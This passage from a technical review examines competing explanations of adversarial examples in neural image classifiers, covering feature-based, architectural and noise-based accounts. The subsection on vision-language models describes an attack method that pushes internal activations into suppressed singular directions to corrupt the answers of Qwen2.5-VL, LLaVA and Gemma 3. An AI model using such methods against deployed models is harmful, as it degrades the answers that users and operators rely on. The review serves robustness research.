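For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the two distances differ only in scale. With two directions, values of 10 and 2 for $Cv_i$ give an added loss of 3.23, while 6 and 6 give 0.88. The formula does not include the class means, because the loss measures how well the fitted distribution matches the data, not how often the classifier errs. A narrow direction therefore adds to the loss even if the classes do not differ along it. The theorem shows that mismatched distances increase the loss, but not that the directions responsible are useful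 features.

Data drawn from normal distributions can also behave quite differently from photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a two-class problem in which training against an arbitrarily strong attacker still gives perfect accuracy on clean test data, even though the perturbations leave almost all the training data effectively mislabelled. The paper notes that this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

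### A training set restricted to robust features

A robust feature can be made to meet the formal definition by adding to it a strong response to some pattern that never occurs in natural images. The sum predicts the label as well as before, but an attacker can now reverse it by adding the pattern. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described a construction of this kind, which combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because under it every dataset has non-robust features. A network with such a combined feature would be sensitive to meaningless changes off the data manifold, as manifold explanations propose. The definition therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and the case for the feature explanation depends on experiments.

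One of these experiments tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, they then picked another training image at random and changed it over 1,000 gradient steps until the network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2 .$$

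Here $g$ gives the activations of that layer. The new image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Because the starting image was random, any of its features that the robust network ignored had no relation to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on both datasets without any attack and tested them on the original test images:

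| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The results held for new networks with a different design from the network used to build the images, so the images did not merely encode that network's weights. But the method lost more than a third of the adversarially trained network's robustness under the weaker attack, and more than two thirds under the stronger one. Part of the loss came from the difference between the training and test images. When Ilyas and colleagues converted the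 test images in the same way as the training images, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.49%.

These figures come from PGD and a similar attack, which can overstate robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust dataset and tested it with AutoAttack. Accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 18.93%, not far below the original result. It varied with data augmentation (random changes to the training images), from 8.24% with none to 20.76% with flips, crops and colour changes. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37%. That budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.87, so robustness to shorter L2 perturbations was unlikely to carry over fully.

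Li and colleagues concluded that the "robust" features are not really robust, which is fair if robustness means matching an adversarially trained network. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply by the six researchers who wrote the original paper, made a narrower claim. It argued that the robust dataset is a counterexample to any theory in which a common ingredient of training, such as a particular design or optimiser, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The re-test does not refute that claim. But the counterexample does not show that the data is the only cause, because an adversarially trained network selected the features that went into the dataset.

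### Learning from mislabelled images

The better-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough for a network to learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image so that an ordinary network would predict that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, so the image looked unchanged. They then labelled each image with its target class, trained a network from scratch on these images, and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

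In one version they chose each target at random. In the other, they always chose the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". A network that learned only from visible content would apply this shift to the test images and get almost all of them wrong. They also ran both versions with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and fish.

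| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random-target training might instead work because the perturbations leak a little of the robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and -1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels have no correlation with the feature's original value, but each perturbation moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label, and a network can learn from that faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of a network's 88% accuracy.

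Engstrom and colleagues point out that the next-class version controls for leaked robust features. If every cat has the label "dog", the perturbation moves the feature only from +1 to +0.9, which still ties a cat's visible appearance to the wrong label. The leakage cannot overcome that, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from something else in the perturbations. The same network gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, the new network did learn from the visible content, giving the correct label on 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%.

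The next-class result also rules out a possibility that the definition leaves open, that networks are vulnerable only because of useless responses attached to robust features. In that case, the perturbations would have changed only the useless part, and a network trained on the perturbed images would have associated the robust part with the wrong class and failed on clean images.

### Perturbations without useful features

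Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that teach a new network nothing useful. He trained one CIFAR-10 network, $f$, as the target of the attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$. His attack looked for an image that $f$ assigns to the target class $t$ while the other ten still give the correct class $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

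With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this succeeded against $f$ on 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a freshly trained network. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbations used for training | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |
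| L2, ordinary PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's attack | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned nothing about the target class from the perturbations that did not transfer. These perturbations may still contain features, since the second term of the attack rewards patterns that make the other ten networks more confident in the correct class. But $f$ made errors that eleven similar networks did not, and a pattern useful to all of them cannot explain those errors. Nakkiran concluded that standard PGD finds features but that bugs are also abundant.

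Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs would not end the problem. They also said the failure to transfer supported their view, because perturbations without shared features should neither transfer to other models nor give a new model anything useful to learn. Both points are sound, but the first leaves open how much of the vulnerability features explain.

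Another of their arguments, that networks learn more readily from the features in the perturbation than from the visible content, holds up less well. They inferred this from the original result of 43.7% against 16.2%. Nakkiran's L-infinity result with ordinary PGD points the other way, at 23.7% against 40.4%. Even with an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original, he found only a small gap. Which signal a network learns more readily evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

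Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. On a scale where black is -1 and white is +1, a linear rule can tell them apart under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the mislabelled images forced the network to change its answer over very short distances.

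In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR as well, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. Fitting such labels is therefore a plausible source of vulnerability in real datasets, but they also found that removing the labels is not enough to make a network robust.

### Other training objectives

All of these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues argued that a feature should count as real only if it also helps networks that learn in other ways, as edges, textures and colours do. They used three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They trained each network on images built to contain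 either robust or non-robust features, then used the same images and their labels to fit a linear classifier to its outputs. They scored the classifier on ordinary test images, as a fraction of the score the same method achieves when trained on natural images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.074 with contrastive learning and 0.141 with a diffusion model. The robust images scored 0.880, 0.775 and 0.861 for the same three methods. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues described non-robust features as shortcuts that work only for the training objective that produced them.

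Part of this gap may come from how the non-robust images were built. Each is a random photograph with a small perturbation, and its label matches only the perturbation. A method that ignores labels will mostly learn the photograph, which dominates the image, so it can score low even if the perturbation contains information about the class.

A further test avoids this problem by starting from random noise, so that no photograph's features are mixed in with the perturbation. Li and colleagues used it to extract non-robust features from a contrastively trained network. Contrastive learning on the resulting images gave 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while supervised training gave only 18.71%, even though it could use the labels directly. This is better evidence that different objectives produce different non-robust features, and it fits Li and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer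 poorly between objectives.

The result narrows the feature account but does not refute it, because non-robust features do help a supervised classifier on new images, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed. Whether a pattern that helps only one kind of training counts as a real feature is partly a matter of definition. But if non-robust features depend on the training objective, the data alone cannot determine which ones a network will learn.

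### What the second network learns

A mathematical account of the mislabelled-data experiment comes from Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained to convergence on images $x_n$ with labels $y_n = \pm 1$ that are almost at right angles to one another as vectors. Earlier work had proved that such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

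$$h(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z \rangle, \qquad \lambda_n > 0,$$

which compares $z$ with every training image. The strongest L2 perturbation towards a target label $t_n$ follows the gradient of $h$:

$$\eta_n = \epsilon \, t_n \, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with each image added or subtracted according to its correct label. The result looks like noise.

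When a second network trains on the perturbed images, each image contributes to its decision rule with the sign of its new label $t_n$. The perturbation already contains $t_n$ as a factor, so the two signs cancel and every perturbation pushes the rule towards $h$. The photographs have no such factor, so under random labels their contributions largely cancel. For a new image that resembles many training images slightly, the photographs' effect grows no faster than $d/N$, while the perturbations' effect grows as $d/\sqrt{N}$. With enough training images, the second network therefore classifies new images as the first does, except those that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

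The proof needs a perturbation budget that scales as $\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas the budgets used in practice scale as $\sqrt{d}$. For CIFAR-10, which has $N = 50{,}000$ training images, the practical budget is more than 200 times larger, ignoring constants. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) later proved a similar result for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, but the networks in the experiments are much deeper.

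Kumano and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, so that the background held no useful content. Networks trained on noise plus perturbations reached 28% to 33% accuracy on real MNIST digits, depending on the norm, but stayed at chance, about 10%, on CIFAR-10.

In one artificial experiment, the first network was trained on random noise with random labels, so it had nothing general to learn. A second network trained only on perturbations of fresh noise could still classify the first network's training data almost perfectly. Perturbations can therefore pass on whatever the first network has learned, including memorised labels.

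In the Distill exchange, Eric Wallace had raised a related possibility, that the second network is learning a copy of the first (distillation). Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation of features was their own hypothesis. A copy of a rule that works only on the training set would fail on new images, but their second network classified new images well. The strongest conclusion the mislabelled-data result supports is that standard perturbations against an ordinary network contain patterns that predict the class on photographs neither network has seen, and that networks of other designs can learn from these patterns.

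The patterns that teach the second network need not be the ones that make the first network err. Nakkiran pictured the gradient as having a feature-carrying component along the data manifold and a random component off it. A second network sees tens of thousands of perturbations, so a weak but consistent component could teach it the classes even if the rest of each perturbation was mostly responsible for fooling the first network. Shamir and colleagues' measurements make this a serious possibility, since the on-manifold part of a perturbation had little effect on the scores. But that part may not match the useful features, because a useful pattern may be too faint for an autoencoder to reproduce. To settle the matter, researchers would have to separate the part of a perturbation that teaches the second network from the part that fools the first, and measure how much they overlap.

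The result also does not explain why networks learn these features. Engstrom and colleagues accept that only certain architectures may be able to learn some useful non-robust features. Sanyal and colleagues add that ordinary training favours simple decision boundaries, which may be less robust than complex ones. They also prove in toy examples that the way a network represents its inputs can drastically change its robustness.

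## Explanations from the network's architecture

A non-robust feature can mislead a classifier only if the classifier's scores change a lot when the input changes a little. Architectural explanations attribute this sensitivity to properties of the network. The earliest starts from a model with no hidden layers.

### Linearity in many dimensions

A linear model scores an input by $w^\top x$, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ does best by moving each of the $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, the score changes by

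$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n .$$

The change in the score grows with $n$ even though the budget stays the same. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives each of the 3,072 input values a weight of size 0.01. With the usual budget of 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.017. The attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, about 55 here. This also explains why training on noise helps so little. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with random noise of size $\epsilon$ added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of digits perturbed with FGSM, only slightly fewer than a network trained normally.

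High dimension alone does not make a linear model vulnerable, however, because the evidence for the correct class can also add up across pixels. In the earlier brightness example, the same attack defeats a linear classifier when the classes average 0.51 and 0.49, but not when they average 0.6 and 0.4. Adding more pixels increases the score and the attack's effect on it in the same proportion. The attack's success therefore depends on how the difference between the classes at each pixel compares with the budget, and that difference depends on the data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples, which they name as a limitation of the linear account.

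Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The most common such part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. When they shifted an image of a digit steadily along the direction that FGSM chooses, the class scores changed almost linearly. The network misclassified the image over long continuous stretches of that path, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

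For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried to build deeper networks with similar resistance to attack, the networks could not fit their training data well. They suspected a trade-off between ease of training and robustness.

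Li, Fan and colleagues tried to test the linear account directly by training MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacking them with FGSM at increasing strengths. Stronger decay clearly changed the networks' confidence, but the accuracy curves for different amounts of decay crossed repeatedly. They concluded that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers, but that the accuracy results did not show that it causes the errors. Even the first conclusion is doubtful, because smaller weights do not make a ReLU network less linear. If we ignore the constants that each layer adds, halving all the weights shrinks the network's scores and confidence without changing any of its decisions.

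Iterative attacks provide a stronger objection. If a network were linear throughout the perturbation budget, a single step would find the worst perturbation, and PGD's further steps would not improve the attack. But PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network well below its accuracy under FGSM, and networks trained against FGSM alone had no robustness to PGD. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows slices of a decision boundary near an image that are flat in some directions and highly curved in others. Linearity explains fairly well why ordinary networks fail after one step, but it explains much less about the vulnerability that remains after adversarial training.

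### Singular values and Lipschitz bounds

Sensitivity can be measured without assuming that the whole network is linear. Apart from its activation function, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. The singular value decomposition of $W$ gives perpendicular input directions (the right singular vectors) and the factor by which $W$ stretches or shrinks each one (the singular values). The largest singular value, $\sigma_1(W)$, is the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch any change in its input.

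For a whole network $g$, the corresponding quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \leq K \|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x' .$$

A small Lipschitz constant can guarantee robustness. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by at least $m$, and $K$ bounds how fast any of these differences can change as the input changes. Then no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can change the answer. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both $m$ and $K$ by ten, so only their ratio matters.

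Computing $K$ exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, as Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, so there is no known efficient method. A common substitute multiplies the largest singular values of the layers. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so for a network of $\lambda$ layers

$$K \leq \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda} \sigma_1(W^{l}) .$$

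If each of 20 layers stretches its input by at most a factor of 2, this bound is about a million. The true constant may be far smaller, because the bound assumes that the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 100, but together the two layers leave every input unchanged. The bound also doesn't account for the units that ReLU switches off. And since $K$ has to hold for all possible inputs, it may reflect steep regions that are nowhere near an image. So although a small product can prove that a network is robust, a network with a large product may still be robust.

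### Low-rank weights

Barsbey and colleagues tightened the product bound by adding a term for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. They used the tighter bound to study compressible networks. In these networks, a few singular values or a few units dominate each layer, so engineers can discard the rest to save memory and computation.

The danger is easiest to see if the overall size of the weights stays fixed. A standard measure of that size is the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and never lengthens a change. If four singular values account for the same norm, each of them is 5, and if one accounts for all of it, that one is 10. The layer is now very sensitive to a few directions, and an attacker needs only one. Barsbey and colleagues proved that

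$$\sigma_1(W) \leq \frac{1-\epsilon_\sigma}{1-\beta_\sigma} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_\sigma} \, \|W\|_F ,$$

where $h$ is the number of units in the layer, $k_\sigma$ is the number of dominant singular values, $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside them, and $\beta_\sigma$ measures how much the dominant ones differ among themselves. The bound rises as $k_\sigma$ falls. A similar result for the L-infinity norm covers layers in which a few units dominate.

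An upper bound doesn't show that a layer is as sensitive as the bound allows, and this one becomes very loose for strongly compressed layers. In the example with a single singular value of 10, the bound is 100, although no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues also derived lower bounds with similar implications, and their experiments provide more direct support. Attacks reliably found the sensitive directions across several architectures and datasets, and the extra vulnerability persisted under adversarial training. It appeared whether the compressibility came from regularisation, came from network design or arose during training. An architecture that forces weights to have low rank is therefore one of several ways to produce this kind of vulnerability. The effect may also depend on the degree of compressibility, since Barsbey and colleagues cite earlier work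 in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and extreme sparsity harmed it.

### Directions that a layer suppresses

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest singular values in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, whereas most research on singular values concerns the largest. If a layer's input lies mostly along directions with singular values near zero, little of it gets through. They proposed that an attacker can use such directions to stop information about the image from reaching later layers.

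Their measure is the average share of the internal vectors' squared length that lies along the $s$ directions the layer suppresses most. For $N$ internal vectors $h_i$ and suppressed directions $v_j$, it is

$$\Psi_s = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{s} \left( \frac{v_j^\top h_i}{\|h_i\|_2} \right)^2 .$$

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested attacks on three vision-language models, which answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. An existing attack, the Blockwise Similarity Attack (BSA), changes an image so that the model's internal vectors point away from their original directions. The new attack adds a reward for increasing $\Psi_s$ at selected layers. They ran it and six other attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with L-infinity budgets from 0.002 to 0.005, and asked each model what the picture showed. They then measured how closely each answer resembled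 the model's answer for the original photograph.

The new attack damaged all three models more than any rival attack did. On a measure of shared wording, it degraded Qwen's answers by a further 30.5% to 97.9% relative to the strongest rival. The extra damage was at most 18.9% for LLaVA and 3.1% for Gemma. Steering Qwen's internal vectors towards the most amplified directions instead degraded its answers only slightly, which is good evidence that the attack on Qwen depends on suppressed directions.

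Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also use these directions to explain why the models differ, but less convincingly. They attribute Qwen's large losses to its having the highest proportion of near-zero singular directions, but by their own counts LLaVA's is higher. A singular value below 0.001 appears in 27.7% of the LLaVA layers they examined, 24.9% of Qwen's and 12.2% of Gemma's. Three models are also too few to establish the relationship.

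They also found that BSA, which is not designed to target suppressed directions, increased alignment with those directions in some feed-forward layers, though not in attention layers. They interpret this as a natural tendency of attacks. But if ordinary photographs produce unusually little activity along these directions, almost any disturbance would increase it, so testing this interpretation requires a comparison with random disturbances of the same size inside the network. Suppression is also unlikely to be the whole mechanism, because a barely visible change to the image has to grow through the early layers before it can redirect the internal vectors. Large singular values may therefore matter in some layers and small ones in others.

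### Networks with random weights

The singular values of a trained network reflect both its architecture and its training. One way to isolate the architecture is to study networks that have had no training, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, considered networks with a single output, whose sign is the answer. They proved that for any fixed input $x$ with $d$ values, most such networks change their answer after a perturbation of length about

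$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 1.8% of the input's own length.

A random linear function shows where this distance comes from. If $w$ is a random direction of length 1, it is almost perpendicular to $x$, so the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, $|w^\top x|$, is typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. For a ReLU network with the input rescaled to length $\sqrt{d}$, Daniely and Schacham showed that the output is small and that the gradient's length stays above some constant as the attacker moves away from $x$. A small change to the input along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign.

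Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for a random two-layer network. With the same scaling, the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, so the network is nearly linear in a region far larger than the attacker needs. They describe the theorem as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. With ReLU units, the attacker can use the same direction for every input, a sum of the first-layer weight vectors with signs given by the second layer.

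Later theorems cover deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) allows any fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. This weight sharing therefore does not prevent adversarial examples, at least before training.

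| Theorem | Type of network | Main conditions | Attack that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the one before | Many very small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation or ReLU | Width less than exponential in $d$, and for ReLU somewhat greater than $d$ | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step |
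| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation (not ReLU) | Fixed depth, layers that do not widen much | One gradient step |

The restriction on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a deep enough random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its answer hardly ever changes. If the outputs are adjusted so that both answers are common, a very deep network still has adversarial examples, but they are probably harder to find in one step. According to *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), greater depth makes the random function rougher.

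These theorems avoid one weakness of the results about spheres and cubes, which apply to every classifier and so cannot explain why people do better than networks. Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. But it does not directly apply to trained networks. A random network's output is close to zero because its weights are unrelated to the input, and training makes them related. In the brightness example with class averages of 0.6 and 0.4 (and the same pixel noise as before), a typical image lies 5.5 from the linear classifier's boundary, which is 45% of the image's length after subtracting 0.5 from each value. With random weights, the figure is 1.8%.

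Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to length 28, which made the predicted distance to an adversarial example 1, ignoring constants, and they found most adversarial examples within a few units. This fits the theory, but the result would be similar if training had tilted the boundary towards the data.

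### The number of parameters

A different theorem concerns networks that have fitted their training data, and relates their sensitivity to their size. A model needs only about as many parameters as it has training examples, $n$, to fit them all. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes about $d$ times as many. If a function $f$ with $p$ parameters fits the training labels with a squared error at least $\kappa$ below the noise level $\sigma^2$, then with high probability

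$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \geq \tilde{\Omega}\left( \frac{\kappa}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} \right),$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is its Lipschitz constant and $\tilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so that no function of the input could predict them perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
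- The parameters are not enormous, and the function changes smoothly as they change.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of +1 or -1. Because the function stays close to its average, it can be near +1 on many inputs or near -1 on many inputs, but not both. One of these two sets has probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$, so the chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like $\exp(p)$ separate functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the bound.

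CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with a hundredth as many parameters would have a lower bound ten times higher. If photographs have a smaller effective dimension, as manifold explanations assume, the required number of parameters falls in proportion.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an MNIST experiment in which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. By similar reasoning, a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained models at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.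 The law concerns training error and L2 distance, whereas the experiment measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks, and the tenfold range for the effective dimension makes the prediction easier to match.

The result also depends heavily on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound for arbitrary data in a bounded region, but it is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. Without the factor of $d$, the bound becomes weak once a network has more parameters than training examples, as most networks do. Other extensions keep more of the original strength, such as one described in *Does Order Matter* (2026) that replaces squared error with a broad family of losses, including those common in classification.

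The law involves label noise, which connects it closely to Nakkiran's black and white images, where fitting wrong labels forced a network to change its output over tiny distances. A larger network can fit such labels with less sensitivity elsewhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network fits the noise might avoid the problem altogether. The law gives a minimum network size for a smooth fit, but it does not imply that ordinary training will find a smooth fit when the network is large enough.

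### Separating architecture from training

Ilyas and colleagues showed that much depends on things other than architecture. They made networks of the same design either almost defenceless or fairly robust by changing only the training images or the training method. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. A network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, but ordinary training does not favour it.

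The architecture still limits what robust training can achieve. Mądry and colleagues showed with small MNIST networks that a network's size matters much more in robust training than in ordinary training.

Many other comparisons change several things at once. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training, but they also enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Li, Fan and colleagues tested two replacements for a network's final linear layer. Both kept higher accuracy under strong FGSM attacks, but the researchers also changed the loss function and did not test a stronger attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench combines a larger network with extra training images, so its lead over older entries does not isolate the effect of its architecture. A fair comparison of convolutional networks with transformers would have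 to match their size, training data, data augmentation and adversarial training, and attack both with an ensemble at least as strong as AutoAttack.

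## Explanations from behaviour: noise, transfer, scale and human judgement

Architectural explanations depend on what happens inside a network. Researchers can also test a classifier by recording only its answers. These tests work the same way on networks of any design, and some also work on people, so they can help show whether only machines are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Errors in random noise

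One of the simplest tests is to add random noise to an image many times and count the model's wrong answers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that this count is enough to predict roughly how close the nearest adversarial example is.

Their argument starts with a flat decision boundary at distance $r$ from the image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every value independently, but only the component that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That component is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many values the image has. The classifier errs when the component exceeds $r$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate $\mu$ and the distance $r$ are therefore related by

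$$\mu = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu) .$$

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies when $\sigma$ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, with a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image of $n$ values, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 values. The classifier can withstand 99% of random perturbations of length 39 and still fail on a chosen one nearly 170 times shorter. To keep every error at least 0.5 away, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, it could err on at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

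The formula also makes the early evidence for "pockets" look less strange. Szegedy and colleagues were struck that noise five times as large as their adversarial perturbations caused errors in an MNIST network only 5% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put the nearest error at an L2 distance of roughly 0.5, which is closer than their perturbations reached, at a length of about 1.6. This is only a rough check because error rates differ between images, but those numbers don't require tiny hidden regions of error.

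Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on five networks. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used one network with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images. The fifth was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each test image they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The agreement is approximate because PGD can miss the nearest error and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

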